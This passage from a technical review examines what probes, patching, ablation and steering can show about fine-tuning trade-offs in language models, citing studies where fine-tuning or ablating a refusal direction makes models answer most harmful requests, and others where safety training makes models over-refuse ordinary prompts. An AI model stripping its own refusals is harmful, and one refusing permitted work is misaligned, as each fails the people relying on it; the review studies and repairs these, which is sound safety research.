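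Similar probe scores in two models also don't show that both use the probed information to the same extent. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) recovers the relation between a concept and its parent category from the states of four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, intervening with the resulting directions had a fairly strong effect on the words the model predicted. In Qwen3 14B, probes often did reasonably well, but the interventions had little effect.

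### Comparing probes before and after fine-tuning

When a frozen probe fails on a fine-tuned model, refitting it on that model shows how much of the drop in accuracy comes from a change in how the model represents the property. Testing a second frozen probe, trained to detect an unrelated property, shows whether the drop is specific to the first property.

The refitted probe may succeed by reading information that the fine-tuned model ignores, as in the example with $h_1$ and $h_2$. To test for this, one can remove the property from both models and compare the change in each model's behaviour with the change from removing the same number of random directions. If fine-tuning stopped a model from using harm information, removing that information should affect refusals much more in the original model than in the fine-tuned one. Counting refusals would bias this test, because a model that already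 answers most harmful requests refuses too rarely for the count to fall much. The change in the logit difference between refusal and compliance is a fairer measure.

### Harm, source or style?

Researchers usually take harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, so a probe can tell them apart by wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-layer states of several chat models. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out requests from the same datasets. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84–100% on the same task, so differences in wording make the task easy.

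The classifiers trained on internal states often performed much worse on other datasets. One trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flagged only 42% of the requests in AdvBench and 29% of those in HarmBench. The states may still contain general information about harm. Both datasets contain only harmful requests, so a badly placed threshold could produce a low score even if harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones. This happened to some extent in the original models that Cao and colleagues probed. At the request's last token, their threshold caught only 27–51% of harmful requests from new sources, although the probes still scored most of these above ordinary requests.

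Another experiment by Wang and colleagues is stronger evidence of a confound. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with something harmless but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The Llama classifier classified only 21% of the altered AdvBench requests as harmless. After GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, that figure rose to 96%. The classifier had evidently learned the phrasing typical of harmful datasets.

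Such a confound affects comparisons between models less than it affects claims about what a probe measures. If every model gets the same prompts, differences between the prompts' sources can't by themselves explain why separation fell in some fine-tuned versions and not in others. But those differences do affect what we can conclude survived fine-tuning. If a frozen probe mostly detects phrasing, its continued success shows only that the fine-tuned model still represents phrasing.

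The best control is a set of pairs that differ in the property and in as little else as possible. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) pairs each question about whether one thing causes another with a question that swaps the two, so both contain the same words. It also keeps each pair together when dividing the data, so a probe can't be trained on one question and tested on the other. Cao and colleagues used 202 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with equal word counts and got nearly the same results as with all their requests. That rules out length as the explanation but not style. To test for style, researchers could run a frozen probe on harmful requests and their harmless rewrites, before and after fine-tuning.

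Removing a confound statistically works only if the confound varies separately from the property being probed. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B for three types of reasoning, taking the examples of each type from a different dataset. The probe was 100% accurate, but accuracy fell to chance after they subtracted everything that a linear model could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Because the dataset and the type of reasoning matched exactly, subtracting one also subtracted the other, and accuracy would have fallen even if the probe had detected reasoning. The drop therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the probe detected only format. It shows that the original score can't be interpreted, but the model may still represent the three types separately. Testing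 that would require examples of all three from the same source.

### What a well-controlled probe does establish

If a probe separates new, closely matched examples and clearly beats a probe trained on shuffled labels, the state must contain the information in a form that a linear readout can recover, so fine-tuning did not erase it from the probed position and layer. The model may still have stopped using the information, or another response may have overridden it. The probe also tests only the distinction in its labels. For example, a probe that separates harmful from harmless requests doesn't show whether the model can still distinguish fraud from violence.

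A failed probe is weak evidence that information was erased, since the information may be stored in a nonlinear form or at another token. But if a range of probes all fail on a state, later layers are unlikely to get the information from that state. Ravichander and colleagues therefore argue that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one.

Comparing probes across layers and positions also suggests where to intervene. In the models with weakened refusal that Cao and colleagues studied, harm separation shrank at the end of the chat template, so the states there are natural candidates for patching. This comparison helps only if the probe's accuracy varies. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe that sorted prompts by task was 100% accurate in all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, although the intervention that affected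 behaviour was concentrated around layer 5. A probe along a single direction narrowed the search to the first 16 layers, but not to layer 5. In a second model, BAGEL, the information was readable only in certain layers, but intervening along a single direction there had no effect.

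## What can patching, ablation and steering not show about causes?

Unlike a probe, an intervention can show that a state inside a model affects what the model does. If researchers replace a state and refusals of harmful requests fall from 70% to 20%, they know that the state affects refusal in this model, on these prompts, when it has the value they inserted. They don't yet know how the model refuses without the intervention, or how fine-tuning changed the model.

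### Two components that can replace each other

Suppose attention heads A and B both detect harmful requests. A later MLP adds 3 to the logit of refusing if it receives a signal from at least one of them. Without that addition, the logit of answering is 2 higher than the logit of refusing.

| Heads working | Refusal's lead | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | Refuses |
| A only | 1 | Refuses |
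| B only | 1 | Refuses |
| Neither | −2 | Answers |

Ablating either head alone leaves the refusal intact, so neither is necessary. Yet each is sufficient, because copying its output into a run where both are ablated restores the refusal. A researcher would conclude from single-head ablation alone that neither head matters, or from restoration alone that each produces the whole effect.

Redundancy also makes it harder to tell which training run caused a model to stop refusing. When either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce refusals, a fine-tuning run that disables only A leaves refusals unchanged. If a second run then disables B, refusals stop, and the second run appears responsible even though it would not have stopped them without the first.

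The same thing can happen within a single layer. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of a state $h = (y, y)$, which stores the same value twice. If a probe reads the first coordinate and a researcher ablates that coordinate, the state becomes $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ from the second. Jiang tested this in small transformers and other sequence models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of ones. After Jiang ablated the probe's direction, a refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 cases.

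On two of the three tasks, ablating that one direction reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which suggested that they hardly used the information. Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done. This eliminated 78–98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model type, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated less than 4%. The first ablation had little effect because it was incomplete.

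In one network, the repeated removal did reduce a new probe's accuracy to chance, and the network still solved the task. Results also varied widely between training seeds, so a single network is a poor basis for a claim about necessity.

When Du and colleagues removed the refusal direction from their SFT model, it still refused 79% of harmful prompts. Refitting a probe after the ablation could show whether the altered states still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

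### Compensation after ablation

In real models, a component may contribute more once another is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then added more to the logit of the model's preferred token. Late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together offset about 70% of the drop in the logit that the replacement would otherwise have caused.

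In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that models from several families compensate when a single attention head is ablated on ordinary text. They compared how much the ablation lowered the correct token's logit with how much the head directly contributed to that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model's prediction improved after the ablation.

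Compensation is usually incomplete, so ablation still finds many important components. But compensation can make comparisons between two models misleading. Suppose a head directly adds 1.0 to the logit of refusing, both before and after fine-tuning. When researchers ablate it, other components restore 0.7 in the original model but only 0.2 in the fine-tuned one, so the logit falls by 0.3 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The head seems to have become more important, but only the other components' compensation has changed. Measuring the head's direct contribution in both models would show that it stayed the same.

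### The inserted value and the score

Some compensation comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head's output often makes the stream smaller, so normalisation magnifies what is left. If the size falls from $S$ to $S'$, the correct token's logit was $\ell$ and the head directly contributed $d$, then the logit changes by

$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell - \frac{S}{S'}\,d,$$

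as long as no other component reacts and the replacement output contributes nothing itself. With $\ell = 10$, $d = 0.3$ and $S/S' = 1.05$, the change is 0.5 − 0.315 = +0.185. Removing a helpful head has raised the correct logit.

Rushing and Nanda saw such increases after setting a head's output to zero in Pythia-160M, a small open model. For another head in that model, they compared three replacement values on the tokens where the head contributed most. The stream shrank on every token when the replacement was zero, on 99% when it was the head's average output, and on 91% when it was the head's output on other text. A finding that holds for only one kind of replacement may reflect the replacement more than the head.

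The choice of score can matter even more. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) fully fine-tuned copies of Pythia-410M on three sets of questions, then copied component outputs from each fine-tuned model into the original. The score was the average log-probability of the reference answer's tokens, including the end token. The table shows how much of the improvement came from the end token, and how much of the improvement the five best of the 408 components carried over.

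| Questions | Improvement from the end token | Improvement carried over by five components |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 6% | 34% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 89% | 93% |
| Biomedical questions (PubMedQA) | 60–63% | 103% |

On the exam questions, five components seem to explain almost everything the model learned. But its accuracy had risen only from 23% to 24%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. It had mainly learned to stop after writing one letter. Asiaee therefore describes the result as a change in the likelihood of the answer sequence, and suggests repeating the test without the end token.

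A patched model combines one model's weights with some of another's activations, and it can score slightly better than the fine-tuned model, as in the 103% result. Its behaviour therefore need not fall between that of the original model and that of the fine-tuned one.

### Patching a direction can create a new pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching along a direction can have the right effect for the wrong reason. Their example is a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

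$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

Only the third unit passes the input on. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

We can patch a run with $x = 1$ using the state for $x = 5$, but only along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along $v$ is (2, 2, 0). The patched state is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. The patch used the difference in the first unit to activate the second unit, which the network never does by itself.

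GPT-2 Small showed a similar pattern when it had to name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. Researchers trained a direction in one MLP's activations so that patching along it would make the model prefer the wrong name. This patch reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching all of the MLP's activations increased that preference by 8%. After the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, patching along it reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

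Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this last test would also reject good explanations. When they apply it to the third unit of the small network, removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. However, they don't rescale the shortened direction to length 1. Rescaling brings the output back to 5, but it also gives 5 for the misleading direction $v$, because this network's output depends on only one direction of the hidden state. The example therefore can't show whether the test works.

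Their objection to the score is stronger. The trained direction changed which name GPT-2 preferred in only 4.2% of cases. A patch can halve the log-odds without changing the answer, by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues defend the score by arguing that several components often carry the same signal, so three effects of this size would together reverse the choice.

Comparing the direction with the whole state is a simpler check. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. In GPT-2, patching the MLP's whole activations has an effect of −8%, and patching the direction alone has an effect of 46.7%. By this rule, the rest of the activations would have an effect of about −55%, so the direction looks powerful only because patching it alone leaves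 out an opposing part.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that training a direction for the largest possible effect tends to produce this kind of excess. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one such direction in the last state before the output moved the model's verdict on film reviews three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across 14 models, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the entire input brought the result close to that effect. Researchers who study refusal often choose a direction from a list of candidates by how strongly it changes refusals. This is a milder form of the same selection, and reporting the whole-state effect would show whether it has inflated the result.

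### Finding a fact and editing it

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, editing the weights there should work better than editing them elsewhere. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the results of causal tracing, a form of patching, with how well edits worked at different layers. The choice of layer predicted part of the edits' success, but the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

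Makelov and colleagues argue that the simplest kind of edit to a model's weights has nearly the same effect as a patch along one direction, so it too can work by activating a normally inactive pathway. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the model stored the fact in the edited weights.

The relation between tracing and editing also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

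Asiaee ran a similar test for fine-tuning by training LoRA only in the layers that contained the highest-ranked attention heads. On maths problems, the average loss was 1.31, compared with 1.28 for random layers and 1.23 when the same number of trainable weights was spread over all layers. On the other two tasks, the chosen layers did slightly better than random ones, but by less than the variation between seeds. This is a weak test of localisation because Asiaee chose the layers by their attention heads alone, although MLPs were among the highest-ranked components in the patching experiments.

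Localisation does seem to help with changing activations. *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) selected attention heads by their measured influence on long answers. Steering a small set of these heads controlled refusal, sycophancy and writing style better than steering heads selected with probes. But knowing which activations affect a behaviour doesn't reliably show which weights to change.

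### Several circuits can explain the same behaviour

Several circuits in a model can each reproduce its behaviour perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each solved the task perfectly on their own, and they could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in 536 ways on average.

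Larger networks had more explanations, although the number fell when a network learned several tasks at once. The last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody has counted the circuits in a large language model. These models have many more components but also learn many more tasks, so the results for small networks don't tell us how severe the problem is in them.

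Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour, so several can be equally good. That may be enough for someone who wants to suppress a behaviour, but not to show that fine-tuning replaced one circuit with another, because two searches could return different circuits from the same unchanged model.

Repeating a search shows how stable its results are. When Asiaee ranked the components of a fixed fine-tuned model using two separate halves of the prompts, the rankings correlated at 0.98. With different prompt templates, the correlation ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. Jiang found a less stable case in which two layers tied for the best probe accuracy. The layer chosen varied with the training seed, and ablation lowered accuracy by 12–14% at one layer but not at all at the other. Comparisons of circuits before and after fine-tuning, such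 as the one by Rojas Nunez and colleagues, therefore need a repeated search on the original model as a baseline.

### Steering that works only on some inputs

An average steering effect can hide large differences between prompts. If steering shifts the logit difference on five prompts by 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, the average shift is 1, even though steering has no effect on one prompt and the opposite of the intended effect on another. Braun (2025) studied this problem in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes of examples were well separated along the steering direction.

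Braun also computed steering directions from seven types of prompt. The directions differed but worked about equally well, so a direction that controls a behaviour may not be the one the model uses to produce it.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six newer models on 38 datasets. Their best predictor of steering success was a signal-to-noise ratio,

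$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where $\mu$ is the difference between the class means and the denominator adds up the variances of all coordinates within each class. If the means are 2 apart and the variances sum to 8, the ratio is 4/8 = 0.5. Its correlation with steering success was 0.76. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio closely tracked how well the difference in means recovered that direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that they haven't shown that better separation causes better steering.

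Suppose researchers recompute the refusal direction after fine-tuning and find that steering with it works less well than before. The later layers may have stopped responding to refusal signals, or the model's internal states may have become more scattered, making the new direction less accurate. Cao and colleagues did find more scatter in the models with weakened refusal. Steering the fine-tuned model with the original direction as well would help to separate these explanations, although that direction may no longer match how the model represents refusal.

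### What patching between models assumes

Patching between an original and a fine-tuned model requires the two to store information in compatible ways. Suppose the original model represents a refusal signal as (4, 0), and its later layers read the first coordinate. Fine-tuning changes the signal to (0, 4), and the later layers now read the second coordinate. Both models refuse equally often. But if a researcher copies the original state into the fine-tuned model, the later layers read 0 and the model answers instead of refusing. The failed patch doesn't show that either model lacks the signal.

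Laubrock's stitching test can reveal such a mismatch. Researchers should check both directions, because Du and colleagues found that patches from the base model into the post-trained model worked far more reliably than patches in the other direction.

Even when the states are compatible, a patch can carry over the effects of changes in earlier components. Asiaee describes a chain in which component $u$ feeds component $v$, which feeds the output. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the weights of $u$. The output of $u$ rises by 1, which raises the output of $v$ and the score. Copying the new output of $u$ into the original model raises the score by 1. Copying the new output of $v$ does the same, although the weights of $v$ never changed. Adding the two results would count the same change twice.

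Patching the residual stream has this problem at every layer. Copying the original model's stream at all positions after layer 16 amounts to running the original model's first 16 layers and the fine-tuned model's remaining ones. High recovery near the output is therefore guaranteed, as it was for the last-layer patch of Guo and colleagues. The increase from one layer to the next is more informative. If patching after layer 15 restores 30% of a behaviour and patching after layer 16 restores 70%, then restoring layer 16's original weights adds 40 percentage points, because the two mixtures differ only in that layer. This holds at least with original layers below it and fine-tuned layers above.

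A patch can also miss part of a change. In one of Asiaee's experiments, fine-tuning altered only three attention heads in a small transformer, so it was known which heads had changed. Patching the best three heads still recovered only 71% of the improvement, because the patch was applied before the heads' output matrices, which fine-tuning had also changed.

### Designs that test whether the change was the cause

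To test whether a change in a component caused a trade-off, researchers have to undo or prevent that change, which means intervening on the weights. Ye and colleagues did this when they restored the most-changed weights of models fine-tuned on factual questions, and Sun and colleagues when they copied fine-tuned weights into a base model. Using both approaches on the same component can give different answers. In this invented example, the figures are rates of over-refusal:

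| | Other weights original | Other weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Component's weights original | 5% | 15% |
| Component's weights fine-tuned | 10% | 45% |

Fine-tuning raised over-refusal by 40 points. Giving the original model one component's fine-tuned weights raised it by only 5 points, while restoring that component's old weights in the fine-tuned model lowered it by 30. Both results are correct. They differ because the component's change raises over-refusal mostly in combination with other changes, so no single percentage describes its share of the increase.

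Restoring weights to their values before fine-tuning also needs a control. Undoing any large part of the training may reduce the trade-off because it undoes what the model learned. Researchers should therefore undo an equally large change to other weights for comparison, and check how well each version still performs the new task.

Freezing a component throughout fine-tuning keeps it from changing, but training can then reach a similar result through other components. If the trade-off still appears, the component's change wasn't necessary for it, but may still have caused it in the unfrozen run. If the trade-off disappears, the model may have learned less overall. The freezing experiment of Li and colleagues didn't rule this out.

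To include the training data as a cause, researchers would have to vary the data and the component together. For the terse biomedical models of Shi and colleagues, they could retrain the original model on the same facts with short or long answers, and with a suspected component frozen or free to change. With five seeds for each combination, that makes 20 training runs. Suppose the short answers make letters 120 words shorter when the component can change, but only 30 words shorter when it is frozen. If all the models learned the facts equally well, and freezing other components of the same size made little difference, most of the data's effect would depend on that component's change. Each combination needs several seeds because fine-tunes that differ only in their seed can behave quite differently, as some of those by Cao and colleagues did.

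Jang and colleagues' experiment on invented capitals comes close to this design, because they varied the earlier training data and shifted an internal state while the model was learning new facts. They changed a state rather than a component's weights, but they did so during training, which is impossible when patching a finished model.

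## Do repairs based on these diagnoses work?

Many repairs for trade-offs constrain a model during training, so a repair can also test a diagnosis. If refusal weakens because the refusal direction drifts, preventing the drift should preserve refusals while the model still learns its new task.

A repair can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. Generic methods, such as lowering the learning rate or penalising every change in the model's output, limit how much fine-tuning changes the model, which usually reduces side effects. A repair aimed at one component also limits change, so it may help for the same reason. Suppose a diagnosis has a 50% chance of being right, and a repair based on it has a 90% chance of working if it is. If generic methods also work, the repair might have a 70% chance of working even if the diagnosis is wrong, so a success would raise confidence in the diagnosis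 to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56%. If generic methods fail, the repair might have only a 10% chance of working under a wrong diagnosis, and a success would raise confidence to 90%.

The comparison also has to include performance on the target task, because a model that learns nothing has no side effects. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) does this for a different problem, in which a student model picks up an unwanted trait from a teacher's answers. After ordinary SFT, a Qwen student gave misaligned answers 30% of the time. A penalty on drift along the trait's direction reduced the rate to 6% without lowering accuracy on the training task. With a generic penalty on changes in output probabilities, reducing the rate to 10% lowered accuracy by 9 points, and reducing it to 4% lowered accuracy by 12 points.

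A fair baseline needs more than one setting of a generic method. In *DataRx* (2026), a lower learning rate preserved more of the models' safety but generally reduced accuracy on the new task. Mixing in randomly chosen safety examples gave very inconsistent results.

### Gentler training

Guo and colleagues link weakened refusal to rising sharpness near the output, and they tested two methods that should limit it: LoRA and adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM). ASAM looks for weights at which the training loss stays low even after a small disturbance $\epsilon$:

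$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} \mathcal{L}(\theta + \epsilon).$$

The adaptive part scales the allowed disturbance to the size of each weight.

After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 75% of harmful requests with full fine-tuning, 63% with ASAM and 2% with LoRA. After 5,000 examples, the rates were 71%, 69% and 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rates in the same order were 64%, 33% and 5% after 100 examples, and 58%, 60% and 9% after 5,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that ASAM and LoRA prevent an early collapse but not the damage that accumulates over longer training.

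These results provide little evidence about sharpness near the output. LoRA and ASAM are generic methods that act on the whole model, and ASAM flattens the loss on the new data, not the loss on refusals. LoRA also protected abilities unrelated to refusal. Full fine-tuning on the 100 examples cut Llama's MMLU score from 69% to 55%, while LoRA left it at 68%. LoRA may simply have changed the model less. It trained for about 20 steps (five passes over 100 examples with a batch size of 32), whereas Cao and colleagues used 200 LoRA steps and found weaker refusal after every Alpaca run.

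It is also unclear whether the repair hurt performance on the target task, because Guo and colleagues tested knowledge and reading but not how well the models had learned to follow Alpaca-style instructions. A more specific test would be to freeze the late MLPs during full fine-tuning and compare the result with freezing equally large MLPs in other layers.

### Holding the refusal direction in place

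Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, found that the refusal direction rotates during fine-tuning, most sharply in the first epoch. To limit this, they record how far each training example's states extend along the original direction and penalise any change. If $r_l$ is the direction at layer $l$ and $x_{l,j}$ the state at answer token $j$, the loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha \sum_{l,j} \big|\, r_l^\top x_{l,j}(\theta) - r_l^\top x_{l,j}(\theta_0) \,\big|,$$

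where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights. If a state's projection falls from 2.0 to 1.4 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, that state adds 0.06 to the loss.

A light penalty throughout training left task accuracy almost unchanged, while a strong one reduced it. The experiments therefore also included a warm-up, with a strong penalty for the first epochs and none afterwards. The training data combined 6,659 worked reasoning problems with 10,000 Alpaca examples. The table gives harmful compliance, averaged over six sets of harmful prompts, four of which use jailbreaks.

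| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 6% | 6% | 19% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61% | 71% | 69% |
| Light penalty throughout | 29% | 63% | 36% |
| Strong penalty as warm-up | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| SWAT | 28% | 31% | 56% |
| 1,000 safety examples added | 35% | not reported | not reported |
| Safety examples and SWAT | 25% | 11% | 21% |
| Safety examples and warm-up penalty | 13% | 9% | 18% |

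With any of these penalties, accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning. The refusal direction also rotated less, as the diagnosis predicts. But the penalty isn't clearly better than methods that ignore the direction. SWAT, which begins by training mainly the modules whose changes do little harm to safety, did better than the penalty on Llama-3, and came within 3 points of it on Llama-3 and Qwen2 when both methods used the safety examples. SWAT and the stronger version of the penalty both use a warm-up, so part of the benefit may come from making the first updates gentler. Extra epochs alone don't explain the benefit, because longer ordinary fine-tuning made safety worse.

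The comparisons include neither a penalty along random directions nor a general penalty on changes in output. A random-direction penalty would be especially informative because it would restrict the states just as much without specifically protecting refusal. Du, Fan and colleagues also tried penalising only the last layer, which lowered Llama-2's harmful compliance to 48%, while penalising all layers lowered it to 29%. This is only weak evidence against the view that the damage lies mainly in the last layer, because a penalty summed over all layers is also stronger.

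Steering a model after fine-tuning has damaged it has been less successful. Lee and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction at every layer of the original models cut refusals from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction changed nothing. But when they steered a Llama model whose refusals had weakened after fine-tuning on harmful data, its refusal rate rose to only 37%, compared with 92% originally. So a direction can be necessary for refusal in the original model but not enough to repair the fine-tuned one.

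Preserving a direction doesn't guarantee that the model still uses it, either. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests whether the model does by ablating the direction at each stage of training and calculating the relative drop in refusals. If refusals fall from 90% to 18%, for example, the drop is 1 − 18/90, or 80%. Applying this test to models trained with the penalty would show whether their refusals depend on the direction the penalty protected.

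### Harmless examples that match the triggers

If the trigger account of over-refusal is right, a model needs training on helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble its harmful training prompts. Xue and colleagues compared safety training that used 248 such prompts, made by removing the harm from the harmful ones, with safety training that used about 22,000 Alpaca examples. Their Llama 3 model refused 5% of ordinary user questions from the Koala dataset before safety training, 57% after training with Alpaca, and 21% after training with the 248 prompts. Harmful compliance on one benchmark fell from 86% to 1% with Alpaca and to 8% with the 248 prompts.

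Alpaca differs from the matched prompts in size and content, so comparing the two can't by itself show that similarity matters. Xue and colleagues therefore also trained on reworded versions of the matched prompts. With the two less similar versions they tested, the model refused 55% and 60% of the Koala questions, about as many as with Alpaca. The benefit therefore depended on similarity to the harmful examples, which a general effect of adding harmless data would not predict. Harmful compliance was also lower with the reworded prompts (3–4%) than with the matched prompts, so some of the matched prompts' gain in helpfulness came with a loss of safety.

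The same principle works without any analysis of internal states. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds one harmless prompt phrased like a jailbreak for every harmful one. In an 8-billion-parameter model, this cut the refusal rate for such harmless prompts from 74–84% to 30–51%, but the success rate of real jailbreaks rose by 3 to 5 percentage points.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

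Kaplan and colleagues attribute lost facts to interference from new facts about similar names. Their repair, self-distillation, first trains the model for one epoch on known facts so that it learns the question format. A frozen copy then serves as a teacher while training continues on known and unknown facts together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\Vert\, p_\theta).$$

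Suppose the teacher gives Italy a probability of 0.9 and Greece 0.1, and the new model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The penalty is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. (The actual version also rescales the logits before comparing them.)

With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts (a gap of less than 1.5 points). Four generic ways of limiting weight changes ended with 78–84% accuracy on held-out facts, compared with 91% for self-distillation. These were a penalty on distance from an earlier snapshot, a version of that penalty that protects the most important weights, LoRA, and weight decay.

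Kaplan and colleagues also retested the invented places with realistic names, setting the snapshot penalty so that its gradients were the same size as self-distillation's. With the snapshot penalty, held-out accuracy still fell by about 10 points, and a stronger penalty helped only by preventing the model from learning the new places. With self-distillation, internal states for known places drifted by about 5%, the same as when the new places had random identifiers. They argue that interference changes the logits of particular answers, which an output penalty, unlike a weight penalty, can restrict directly.

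This rules out the idea that any limit on how much the model changes works equally well, but it doesn't show that interference is the cause. A penalty on changed outputs should also help if the model has learned to guess, or if it still holds the facts but has become more likely to give other answers. A more specific repair would be to rehearse the known facts most similar to the new ones, which could be compared with rehearsing the same number of dissimilar facts. Only the interference account clearly predicts that rehearsing similar facts would work better.

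Developers who don't want the model to learn new facts can instead train only the attention weights. The researchers tested both repairs on 15,000 Alpaca examples. Held-out factual accuracy fell from its peak by 7.4 points with ordinary SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. On AlpacaEval, where another model judges the answers, the judge preferred the model's answers 39% of the time before training, and 51% after ordinary SFT, 52% after self-distillation and 47% after attention-only training. Freezing the MLPs therefore reduced the intended gain.

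### Preserving access to facts

Chen and colleagues concluded that their medical models still stored many of the trivia facts they got wrong. Their repair, recall-anchored distillation, also uses the original model as a teacher, but on 10,000 passages of general text instead of the training questions. Switching off the LoRA weights turns the fine-tuned model back into the original, so the method needs no second copy in memory. It penalises differences between the two models' predictions at each token of a passage's continuation, with a cap so that a few tokens can't dominate the penalty.

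| Model | Trivia, original | Trivia, ordinary SFT | Trivia, same text without teacher | Trivia, with teacher | Medical exam, ordinary SFT / with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 44% | 33% | 52% | 59% / 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33% | 23% | 16% | 24% | 61% / 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 31% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 56% / 55% |

Training on the same text with the ordinary loss worked much worse, so the gain came from the teacher's probabilities, not from more training on the text. But the method recovered only 36%, 4% and 27% of the lost trivia accuracy in the three models. A prompt with four worked examples had corrected 90% of a sample of Llama's errors without retraining. That figure isn't directly comparable with the other three, because the prompt might also have made some correct answers wrong.

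The prompt is also better evidence for the diagnosis, because it recovered answers from the damaged model. Distillation keeps the model close to the original throughout training, which could equally prevent lost facts or poor formatting, so its success can't show which would have happened without it.

### Training answers the model already knows

Becker and colleagues changed the training answers instead of the training procedure. Their method, Recall Rewrite, splits each answer into claims, writes five questions about each factual claim, and samples two answers per question from the base model. It keeps a claim if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and no more than two produce a contradicting one. Another model then rewrites the answer without the other claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

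This repair for factual errors raised the share of correct claims in Qwen3-4B's biographies from 36% after ordinary SFT to 56%. But the model declined 252 of the 500 requests instead of 4, and the number of correct claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Average scores on general tests fell by about a point. The repair also caused some over-refusal on IFEval, where the model refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

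An existing method that removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability raised the share of correct claims to 45%. It did so with only 3 refusals and almost no fall in the number of correct claims, so refusals aren't the whole explanation. The controlled comparison by Becker and colleagues is still the strongest evidence, although it doesn't identify an internal cause. In that comparison, accuracy was higher only when the model already knew all the factual claims in its training answers.

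### Repairs for length

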